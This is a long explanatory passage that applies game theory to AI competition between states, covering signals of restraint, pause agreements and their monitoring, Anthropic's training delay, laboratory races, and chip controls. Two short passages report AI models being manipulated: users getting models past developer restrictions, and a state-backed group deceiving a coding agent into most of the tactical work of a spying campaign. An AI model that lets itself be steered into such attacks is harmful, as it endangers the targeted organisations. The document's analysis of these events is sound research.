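### Why spending cannot prove restraint

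A state that is behind may worry more about what the frontrunner will do with its lead than about the size of the gap. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the extreme case in which the United States might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning lasting dominance over every other state. They doubt that AI will make this possible. But a rival that expects such an advantage might attack first, so the United States would want to show that it would not use the advantage to threaten the rival's survival.

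Their game has three steps:

1. The United States learns whether it is restrained or aggressive, which the rival cannot see, and chooses a signal.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack.
3. If there is no attack, the United States gains the advantage and decides whether to use it against the rival.

Suppose war costs each side 10. Dominating the rival is worth 50 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one, and being dominated costs the rival 100. If there is neither war nor domination, both get 0. (The numbers are illustrative.)

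| | Restrained United States | Aggressive United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff if the rival attacks** | −10 | −10 |
| **Payoff if the rival does not attack** | 0 | 50 |
| **Most it would spend to prevent an attack** | 10 | 60 |

A costly signal usually works because a sender with good intentions will spend more on it than one with bad intentions. Here, an aggressive United States would spend more than a restrained one. If a restrained government spent 8 on, say, a large foreign aid programme to show goodwill, an aggressive one would spend 8 too, since it would then avoid a war and go on to dominate the rival. A restrained government would give up on the signal before the amount was high enough to deter an aggressive one.

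The rival therefore learns nothing from the spending and relies on its initial beliefs. It attacks if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 10%, because its expected loss from domination is then greater than its loss from war. Spreading the payments over time does not help if the United States has to pay them whatever it does.

### When a penalty works

A penalty that applies only if the United States uses its advantage against the rival works differently. If the penalty is at least 50, even an aggressive government does no better by dominating the rival than by leaving it alone. Patell and Guest show that both types of government will then accept the penalty and neither will use the advantage. The rival still can't tell which type it faces, but the type no longer affects how it will be treated.

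A penalty can reveal the United States' type only under stricter conditions. An aggressive government must dislike leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that the rival will eventually catch up. If holding back is at least as bad for this government as war, and the penalty is at least 60, it would rather face an attack than accept the penalty. The rival can then correctly infer from a refusal that the government is aggressive, but it responds by attacking, which starts a war.

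It is hard to find a penalty that is large enough and that a dominant state could not escape. Damage to its reputation would probably be too small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries would have little power to punish a state that no longer needed them. A sum of money that seems large today might also matter little to a country that AI had made much richer.

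Patell and Guest suggest that the United States place assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it breaks its commitment. The deposit would have to be worth at least as much as dominance. It would also have to stay in escrow, because an aggressive government could otherwise wait to get it back before acting. For example, the United States could keep a large number of American AI chips in a country it does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a violation. A dominant United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to move against the host and the rival at the same time.

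Other proposals would make domination harder instead of more expensive. For example, the United States could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or AI systems that refuse to help threaten another state's survival. Neither would reassure a rival unless the rival could check that the restrictions worked and that the United States had no unrestricted systems elsewhere. Users can still get AI models to do things their developers tried to prevent, so the AI restrictions would be hard to trust even if the United States were sincere.

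A restrained government can also turn aggressive. If this happens with probability p and the government would then use its advantage, the rival holds back only if 100p is at most 10, which means p is at most 10%. Patell and Guest apply this limit to penalties as well as to other signals. But a penalty that outweighs the gain from dominance deters a government even if its intentions change. The limit matters if the new government values dominance more than it fears the penalty, or if the rival relied on the old government's good character instead of a penalty.

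Uncertainty about the technology makes reassurance easier. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and a 40% chance that it would then use it. The chance of being dominated is 12%, above the 10% threshold, so the rival attacks. If limited measures such as sustained diplomacy and stronger congressional control over the use of force lowered the 40% to 30%, the chance of being dominated would fall to 9% and the rival would hold back. Such measures might be enough for a rival that doubted both American dominance and American aggression, though they would not convince one that was certain of both.

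## Testing whether an agreement would last

A state that gains from an agreement may later gain more by breaking it. After finding an equilibrium in which the states cooperate, the modeller therefore checks whether any of them would prefer to leave at a later date.

### When keeping the promise stops paying

A plan is time-inconsistent if the state that made it will later prefer to depart from it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. The leader's offer in the technology game is an example, because the leader would rather withhold what it offered once the follower has joined. Such a plan would fail even if the same people stayed in office with the same aims. The AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, ended because a new administration wanted something else.

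Dependence makes the problem worse. Suppose access is worth 3 a year to the follower, and going alone is worth 2 a year while it maintains its own programme. If it joins, the programme decays, and from the second year going alone would be worth only 1. The leader can then threaten to withdraw the technology and demand payments of up to 2 a year, which leaves the follower with 1. Over two years the follower gets 3 + 1 = 4, the same as it would have got alone. Over three years it gets 5 instead of 6. A follower that foresees this will accept only a short agreement, or will keep paying for a programme it barely uses.

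Europe has moved in the second direction since the American order of June 2026 cut off foreign access to two leading models. Five days after the order, Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) described allies' alarm. By 2 July the EU and the UK had announced what Adshead's *Data dive* (2026) called a wave of measures to support their own technology. In Reiners' view, the brief shutoff increased Europe's desire for AI sovereignty (*Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, 2026). Governments usually need more than three weeks to prepare such measures, so the order probably strengthened a policy that was already under way.

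A deposit can remove the temptation to break a promise. Jiang and colleagues extend their market game to a fixed number of rounds. If the leader cheats, an outside body reduces its payoffs in all later rounds. This cannot deter cheating in the last round, which has no later payoffs to reduce, so the leader also has to pay a deposit at least as large as the gain from cheating once. In the investment game with g at 1/2, cheating raises the leader's payoff from 36 to 40.5, so a deposit of 4.5, or one eighth of the 36, would be enough, although two great powers would still have to find somebody they both trusted to hold it.

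### What repeated play can enforce

States that deal with each other year after year may not need an outside body, because each can punish a broken promise by ending cooperation. Suppose the two states play the simultaneous technology game every year with no fixed end. They cooperate until one of them cheats, after which the leader always withholds and the follower always goes alone. A leader that cheats gains 1 this year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3).

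Let d be the weight the leader puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's. The later losses then add up to d + d² + d³ + … = d/(1 − d). This sum is at least 1 if d is at least 1/2, so a leader that values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's will keep its promise.

The weight d must also reflect the chance that there will be no next year. If the leader would otherwise weight next year at 0.9 but sees a 50% chance that an AI breakthrough will settle the contest first, d is only 0.45 and cooperation fails. Cooperation also fails from the start if the players know which round will be the last. The leader would cheat in that round whatever had happened before, so the threat to end cooperation would not deter cheating in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

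In the China–India game, cooperation would not last even if both countries had unlimited patience. Permanent cooperation gives China 6 a round, and India can enforce it only by threatening something worse. But China can guarantee itself an average of 7.6 a round, whatever India does, by playing its maximin strategy, which is to offer one time in five. China would therefore rather accept the punishment forever than cooperate. This result does not depend on the doubtful payoff of 10 for a refused offer. If that payoff were 7, China could still get at least 7 in every round by withholding.

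The payoff of 10 matters if cooperation is worth more to China than 6. At 7.5, for example, China can guarantee itself about 7.86, so cooperation still fails. The guarantee stays above the value of cooperation until that value reaches 8. At 8 or more, China has no reason to cheat even in a single round. With Wu's other payoffs, then, repetition never turns failed cooperation into permanent cooperation. It can do so if a refused offer is worth 7. Cooperation worth 7.5 then lasts if China's d is at least 1/2, because China gains 0.5 once by cheating and loses 0.5 in every later round.

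With the original payoffs, patient states could sustain a partial arrangement. If they cooperated in half the rounds and India turned down China's offer in the other half, China would average 8 and India 4.5. But this works only because the payoffs assume that China benefits from being refused. If a refused offer is worth 7 to China, no arrangement can give India more than 4 while still giving China at least the 7 it can guarantee itself.

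### How long a halted frontrunner stays ahead

Punishment also takes time, so a state that cheats in secret may win before its rival responds. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models two rival powers that agree to pause frontier AI, and asks how much time each would have to respond if the other secretly broke the pause.

The laggard advances in two ways. It does its own research, which closes a units of the gap each month. It also learns from the frontrunner through diffusion, the spread of ideas and methods, which closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. If the frontrunner halts when the gap is G, the laggard catches up after

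ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months

Diffusion is fast when there is a lot to copy and slows as the laggard gets close. Suppose the frontrunner halts with a six-month lead, and the laggard's initial speed would close the gap in six months. If diffusion supplies about 80% of that speed, the laggard covers roughly 70% of the distance in the first six months and needs another six for the rest. The frontrunner can therefore halt for about twelve months before the laggard catches up.

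The six-month lead and the twelve-month catch-up time are both judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The share of progress due to diffusion is calculated from them, and nobody has measured it directly. If the catch-up time stayed at twelve months, the share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead.

### How much monitoring an agreement needs

The frontrunner also moves first in the negotiations, so here it is the leader:

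1. The frontrunner proposes a level of monitoring, m, and the laggard accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race.
2. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, then simultaneously choose whether to pause or secretly advance.
3. If one cheats, monitoring reveals it at an average rate of m findings per month. If a finding comes in time, the other state decides whether to restart its own programme.

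| Outcome for one state, before paying for monitoring | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

These payoffs come from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each state, and full control over the outcome is worth another 4, which the states share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a state's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. So if both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

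A state that discovers cheating in time will restart racing, because its payoff is 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting. Its threat to restart is therefore credible by Selten's test.

Monitoring first has to be strong enough to deter cheating. If P is the chance that the rival finds out in time, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2P on average, while complying yields 2.5. Cheating is no longer better than complying once P reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. If monitoring detects cheating at random times, at an average rate of m per month, the chance of at least one detection within w months is 1 − exp(−m·w). For this chance to reach 32%, m has to be at least about 0.383/w.

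The monitoring must also be light enough for both states to accept. Monitoring at level m lowers each state's payoff by 27m, and pausing together gives each state 1.5 more than racing, so neither will agree to an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month.

Both conditions can hold only if w is at least the critical window of 0.383/0.056, which is 6.89 months with unrounded figures. If a state has less time than this to discover and respond to a breakout, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

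At the start of the pause the frontrunner has 12 months, so 0.032 findings a month are enough to deter cheating. At that rate it would take about 31 months on average to discover a cheat, and a breakout would still have a 68% chance of success. Such a low rate deters cheating only because the cheat risks losing the gains from cooperation. A government that wanted to keep the chance of a successful breakout below 10% would need six times as much monitoring, at a cost of about 5.2, and both states would then prefer to race.

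### Why time runs out during a pause

Neither state's AI improves during the pause, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. So the later the laggard starts cheating, the faster it catches up, even though the visible gap has not changed.

| Month of the pause | Time for the laggard to catch up (months) | Monitoring needed per month | Payoff after paying for it |
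|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below the critical window at month 18.9. After that, each state would get less from cooperating than the 1.0 it gets from racing, so neither would agree to the monitoring. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, has the United States and China pause for five years from 2035. With these numbers, voluntary cooperation would last less than a third of that time.

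### What would make the agreement last longer

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The proposed pause lasts 36 months in every row.

| Change | Critical catch-up time (months) | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never starts |
| The frontrunner needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
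| Both do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| The frontrunner would win 55% of control in a race | 8.94 | 10.8 |
| The laggard has as much computing power | 6.89 | Never starts |

With cheaper monitoring, cooperation lasts for as long as the model applies. After month 31.8, the scheduled restart would come before a party that cheated could catch up.

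Under matched safety research, the laggard commits to doing as much safety research as the frontrunner, and inspectors check this along with the pause. In a simulated 36-month pause, this lowers the chance of catastrophe by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk assumed in the game raises the payoff from pausing together to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and both states willing to pay more for monitoring. The commitment ends if either state cheats, so it reduces the risk only while both comply. Safety research that also made racing safer would support the agreement less and could encourage bolder use of the technology. The benefit of matching disappears if the extra inspections raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

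A laggard with as much computing power as the frontrunner is harder to deter. Even if it is six months behind and learns nothing from the frontrunner, it catches up in 4.4 months, because its own research does not slow as the gap closes. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would let an agreement start, but by Gan's formula the agreement would last only about five months.

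If the two states are also equal in capability, a state that cheats gets ahead immediately, and no amount of monitoring can prevent this if any lead is decisive. If a lead must be worth twelve months of full-speed progress to be decisive, cooperation can hold until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, cooperation never starts.

American chip controls could make a later agreement easier to enforce by limiting China's computing power. But if the frontrunner's advantage also gives it more control in a race, as in the seventh row, the laggard gains less from an agreement and has more reason to cheat. Giving the laggard the larger share, 55%, would extend cooperation to month 25.7.

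### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The shrinking window is a more robust result because it requires only that computing power grows and the gap stays frozen. But it would change if the agreement limited the building of data centres as well as research.

Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium at every level of monitoring, because a state that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. Monitoring can therefore make cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

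The model treats a state that overtakes its halted rival as having won. Yet in Gan's simulation, a laggard that cheats from the first day still loses the race, even if its rival doesn't respond for the full 36 months. The frontrunner restarts on schedule and, at month 39.6, becomes the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Cheating is therefore worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the laggard could use it for coercion.

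The frontrunner might also cheat. Gan fixes the laggard's response time at 12 months, but the frontrunner's growing computing power could shorten that too. In one version of the model, this ends cooperation earlier, at month 12.4.

Greater danger can make the agreement harder to sustain. A race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe in the game and 80% in the simulation. If the chance were 80% whether one state advanced or both did, a state that discovered cheating would get −0.2 by restarting and 0 by waiting, so its threat to restart would not be credible and no monitoring could deter cheating. With the simulated risks, the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can hold only from then until month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible immediately, but the agreement is worth so little that it ends almost at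 once. Halving the monitoring cost would extend it to month 5.3.

The model's cost of monitoring covers only money and effort. Inspections can also weaken a state's security by revealing its secrets, which would make governments less willing to accept inspections. False alarms would also make an agreement harder to sustain. But Gan suggests that regular renewals, which the model does not include, could help because states that expect to keep cooperating have more to lose by cheating.

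### When one side slows down alone

A frontrunner can also pause without an agreement. The simulation gives the chance of catastrophe under two assumptions about when the danger ends.

| | Danger ends when the first state finishes | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| **Both race** | 80% | 99% |
| **The frontrunner alone pauses for 12 months** | 29% | 94% |
| **Both pause for 24 months** | 7% | 79% |

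Under the first assumption, a 12-month joint pause gives 27%, hardly better than pausing alone. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause, since a frontrunner that pauses alone for 12 months has used up its whole lead.

The clearest recent example of one-sided restraint comes from the American AI company Anthropic. On 30 November 2026, its head announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant passage. The delay runs from November to January, at least six weeks. It was not prompted by an incident and is meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports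 that the company will extend the delay if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities is only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is short because the company's other research continues while pretraining is on hold.

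Another of Anthropic's measures might do more. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
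|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the AI Futures Project's median estimates, and they assume the rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

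Anthropic's delay is not a move by the United States in a game with China, because other American companies can keep training and the country's best AI may not slow down. Amodei opposes a general pause and wants to keep export controls on China while seeking coordination on safety. Anthropic can also end its delay whenever it likes. As one reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out, outsiders cannot easily tell a pause from a normal gap between training runs. Anthropic has begun to let evaluators work inside the company, and they could help outsiders tell the difference.

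Amodei's announcement makes more sense as a first move aimed at other companies. He expects responsible practices to spread because recruits and customers reward them, which would make safety efforts strategic complements. The delay is too recent to show whether rivals will follow.

Lifland doubts that action within one country can make the risk very small, because he thinks that would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. A government that did this would be a leader in the full sense, and a six-month lead would give it about twelve months to reach a deal before China caught up.

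## Checking the model against evidence

After solving a model, the modeller can compare its predictions with two kinds of evidence. Laboratory experiments show whether people in the roles of leader and follower act as the model predicts when everyone knows the payoffs. The historical record shows how real states acted, but nobody knows their payoffs for certain.

### Whether followers give way

In *Stackelberg beats Cournot* (2001), Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann tested von Stackelberg's model in a laboratory experiment. They compared markets where two firms chose their output simultaneously with markets where one firm chose first. Half of the set-ups matched players with opponents at random, and the other half kept them in the same pair.

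When players chose output simultaneously, those matched at random settled at the predicted equilibrium, while fixed pairs partly colluded by producing less. Total output was higher when one firm moved first, under both kinds of matching, as the theory predicts. But when leaders tried to exploit their position, followers often punished them by producing more than their best reply, which lowered the price for both firms. Given how followers behaved, leaders would have earned much more by producing less than the predicted amount.

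In the investment game with g at 1/2, a leader that invests 12 expects the follower to invest 6. If the follower invests 10 instead, its own payoff falls from 18 to 10, but the leader's falls from 36 to 12, far below the 32 it would get in simultaneous play. A follower that hates being worse off than the leader may prefer this outcome. If so, its choice is rational and the modeller has given it the wrong payoffs. States that compete for rank probably care about relative position at least as much as students in a laboratory do.

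Results from laboratory contests between three players fit the theory less well. In theory, total investment rises when players move one after another, because early movers invest heavily and later ones give way, but in the experiments it fell. Later movers responded to high investment by investing heavily themselves, and first movers learned to invest less. A state that spends heavily to discourage a rival could therefore provoke the rival into doing the same, even if g is positive. Fonseca, Müller and Normann tested Hamilton and Slutsky's early-or-late game in 2006 and also found little support for its predictions about who leads.

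Governments are groups, and groups may play differently from individuals. Müller and Tan (2011) note in *Who acts more like a game theorist?* that earlier experiments on games played once had found groups closer than individuals to the subgame-perfect equilibrium. In their own Stackelberg market experiment, groups and individuals behaved alike when they played once, but groups were further from the single-round equilibrium when the market was repeated. States deal with each other repeatedly, so cabinets and expert staff may not bring them closer to that equilibrium.

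### When followers have to pay to look

*The Fragility of Commitment* shows that, in theory, even a tiny cost of observing the leader's move can eliminate the leader's advantage. John Morgan and Felix Várdy tested this in an experiment, published in 2004, in which the follower could pay to see the leader's move. Leaders kept most of their advantage when looking was cheap and lost it when looking was expensive. Followers looked less often as the price rose, but the players did not settle into any equilibrium of the game.

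Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that real followers are rarely so certain about the leader that they gain nothing by observing its move. They also give an example where the leader doesn't know whether the follower can see its move. The leader gets 7 if it produces a large amount and the follower gives way, and 6 if both produce moderate amounts. It would get 10 if it produced a moderate amount but the follower gave way, expecting a large one. If the follower can see the move with probability 3/4 or more, the leader produces the large amount and the follower gives way. If the probability is 2/3 or less, both produce moderate amounts. Between 2/3 and 3/4, there is no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning strategies without randomization.

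The leader's advantage also depends on what the follower can pay to see. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005), the follower can pay to see either the leader's effort or the result of that effort, which also depends on luck. If it can see only effort, the advantage disappears however low the price, because the follower can work out the effort without looking. If it can see the result, the advantage survives if the price is low enough, because nobody can predict luck.

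In AI, other states can observe both effort and results. Budgets and data centres show effort, while released models and their test scores show results, which anyone can see almost for free. On this theory, a state that wants its lead to influence others should rely more on what its models can do than on what it has spent. This is in tension with the argument that data centres serve as commitments, although a data centre cannot disappear once the follower has observed it.

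### An AI race in the laboratory

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han designed an experiment closer to AI, in which two players act as companies in a development race. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and compared them with the human players. Both players choose at the same time in every round, so the game has no leader, but it is evidence about how people respond to payoffs and risk.

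In each round, a player develops safely and advances 1 step, or unsafely and advances 1.5. The round also pays a small amount:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round it ends with probability 0.2, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead when it ends wins 100, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner then risks losing everything, including its earlier payments. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the condition.

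Domingos and Han used an evolutionary model as a benchmark, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. It predicts unsafe play 99% of the time with a 10% cap, 98% with a 60% cap and 2% with a 90% cap. But they found no clear difference between people in the 60% and 90% conditions. Across all conditions, people played unsafely in 56% of the first five rounds.

People responded more to each other, and were more likely to be unsafe if the rival had just been unsafe or if they were behind. The second pattern fits the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in which the laggard gambles, but it came from an exploratory analysis, and the experimenters did not assign who was ahead. Risk is also different from effort. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, ran laboratory patent races and found that average effort was highest when players were tied.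 A laggard could therefore take more risks while working less hard than it would in a close race.

The seven language models in the main comparison ranged from 17% unsafe play (GPT-5-nano) to 83% (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was not far from the human average, but most models showed a much narrower range of behaviour than people did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven typical patterns, the human players showed all eleven. The Claude Opus 5 races they compared showed only two, each starting with both players being safe.

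These results are a poor guide to what governments would do, or even to what the same models would do with different instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead. When the instructions described the company's head as a strong risk-taker, the pattern reversed, and the model was unsafe 50% of the time in last place and 63% of the time in the lead.

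Pham and colleagues also checked whether a language model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. It was not one of the seven models, so its errors are weak evidence about stronger models. Still, they show why anyone who replaces human players with language models should test whether the models understand the game before interpreting their choices.

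### What followers have done since 2022

In the technology game, a follower proceeds on its own when the leader withholds technology. China is the main test of this prediction, because the United States has withheld its best chips from China since October 2022.

Much of China's behaviour fits the model. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, and in May 2024 the government added about 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) to its national chip fund. The government has also discouraged purchases of H20 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Chinese developers have replaced American ones such as Meta as the leaders in open-weight models.

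But Chinese developers did not build these models entirely on their own. DeepSeek stated in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 limits. Chinese developers may also have learned from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026), three US security agencies accused six companies in September 2026, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale".

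Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

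States can also use a rival's models covertly. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group deceived Anthropic's coding agent into doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations.

So the follower has a third choice, copying. Suppose that in the technology game, copying is worth 2.5 to the follower when the leader withholds. The follower would then copy instead of going alone, but it would still accept an offer to join, because joining is worth 3. Copying also makes withholding less attractive to the leader. In the China–India game, China withholds because it gets 7 from withholding and 6 from cooperating. If India could copy enough to reduce China's payoff from withholding below 6, China would make an offer.

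Middle powers have rarely made a clean choice either.

| Follower | What the United States did | How the follower responded |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Cut off two leading models in June 2026 | Supported its own technology and joined Pax Silica |
| United Arab Emirates | Attached conditions to chip exports | Accepted them in return for a large AI campus |
| India | Announced caps on chip purchases in January 2025, then dropped them | Continued a national programme that relies heavily on foreign chips |

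India was already investing in its own AI when the United States announced the caps in the Diffusion Rule, so that investment may not have been a response to them. The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission, worth about $1.25 billion, in March 2024, ten months before the rule. The mission spends a large part of its budget on computing power.

The European response is easier to connect to denial of access. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access in June 2026 without warning or any contractual remedy. But for Europe, going alone may largely mean running a Chinese model on American chips, which is very different from the independent research in the technology game.

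### Why the effect of denial is hard to measure

Nobody has observed what China would have done without the controls. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, so it would probably have kept investing anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that its spending on AI chips rose from 10 to 30 after the controls. That rise is consistent with the controls adding 2, if spending would have reached 28 without them, or 20, if it would have stayed at 10.

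The gap between the two countries' models is similarly hard to interpret. A lag of three to seven months could mean that the controls failed, or that China would have drawn level without them. Companies could also buy chips before new limits took effect and buy redesigned ones afterwards, so the record mostly shows the effects of partial restrictions and of companies expecting more of them.

A state may also work harder because of a control and still achieve less. In the investment game, however, a control can reduce effort. If the leader invests 12 and a chip control lowers the follower's return per unit from 12 to 10, the follower cuts its investment from 6 to 4. The technology game instead predicts that the follower will turn to independent research.

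Both predictions could be right about different parts of the industry. The controls remove a strong competitor from Chinese chipmakers' home market, which raises the return on their research. They also make the chips that Chinese companies need to train models scarcer, which lowers the return on those companies' research. A useful test would therefore study the two groups separately and compare controlled products with similar uncontrolled ones.

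Even that comparison would be imperfect, because the United States restricted the chips it considered most important, and China had the most reason to replace those even without the restrictions. The reversals don't help much either, because the block on the H20 was too short for anyone to build a chip factory, and buyers knew that the rule might change again.

The record therefore supports only the claims that denial has not stopped a capable follower from continuing, and that followers with the resources to do so try to become less dependent. It does not show that denial caused the independent research or that an offer would have prevented it.

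### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer can find many of a model's weaknesses in an afternoon, with five checks:

1. **Recompute the equilibrium.** Look for any move that would make a player better off, including moves the modeller left out. Wu's solution fails here because it differentiates with respect to the wrong country's probability.
2. **Reverse the order of moves.** Solve the game with each player leading and with simultaneous choices. If the answer changes, the modeller needs a reason for the chosen order.
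3. **Vary each payoff to its tipping point.** Find the value at which the prediction changes, then ask whether the true value could plausibly lie on the other side.
4. **Check the commitment.** Ask whether the follower can see the leader's move and what the leader would lose by undoing it.
5. **Ask who supplied the numbers.** Separate measurements from expert judgement and from values chosen for illustration.

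A good exercise is to take the AI race that Domingos and Han studied, in the condition with a 90% cap, and average every payoff over the random length of the race.

If both players are always safe, each gets 59. The evolutionary benchmark predicts that most players will start safe and then copy the rival's last move, and two such players also get 59 each. But a player facing such a rival can do better by playing safe for the first four rounds, when the race cannot end, and unsafe from the fifth round on. The rival copies the switch one round late, so it always finishes half a step behind. The first player gets about 64.5 on average, even allowing for the risk of losing everything. Two players who copy each other are therefore not in a Nash equilibrium. The benchmark does not show this because the better strategy is not among the four it includes.

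Suppose one player leads by committing to a strategy first. If the leader commits to always being safe, its rival needs only one unsafe round to win. The rival gets about 97 and the leader gets 8.6. If the leader commits to always being unsafe, the rival does best by being safe once and unsafe in every other round. The rival then loses on purpose, because only winners face the risk, and gets 16.6, while the leader gets 11.8. Of these two commitments, the leader does better with always being unsafe. Unlike in Myerson's game, one player's visible restraint does not lead the other to show restraint.

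Whether it is an equilibrium for both players to always be unsafe depends on the cap. Below about 76%, neither gains by changing strategy. Above that, each would rather lose deliberately. With the cap at 90%, the prize would have to be almost 300 instead of 100 to make constant unsafe play an equilibrium again.

The players cannot commit to a strategy, because they choose afresh in every round and nothing binds them. The results with a leader therefore describe a different game, which would need something like an inspector with the power to punish.

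The designers chose the payoffs rather than measuring them at AI companies. The prize is 100 and each round pays at most 2.4, so winning is almost all that matters, and half a step is enough to win. For anyone applying the game to states, the most important choice is who bears the danger. In the game, a reckless winner loses only its own earnings, and its rival is unharmed. A reviewer concerned about catastrophe would have to make the rival share the loss and then repeat the checks from the first one.
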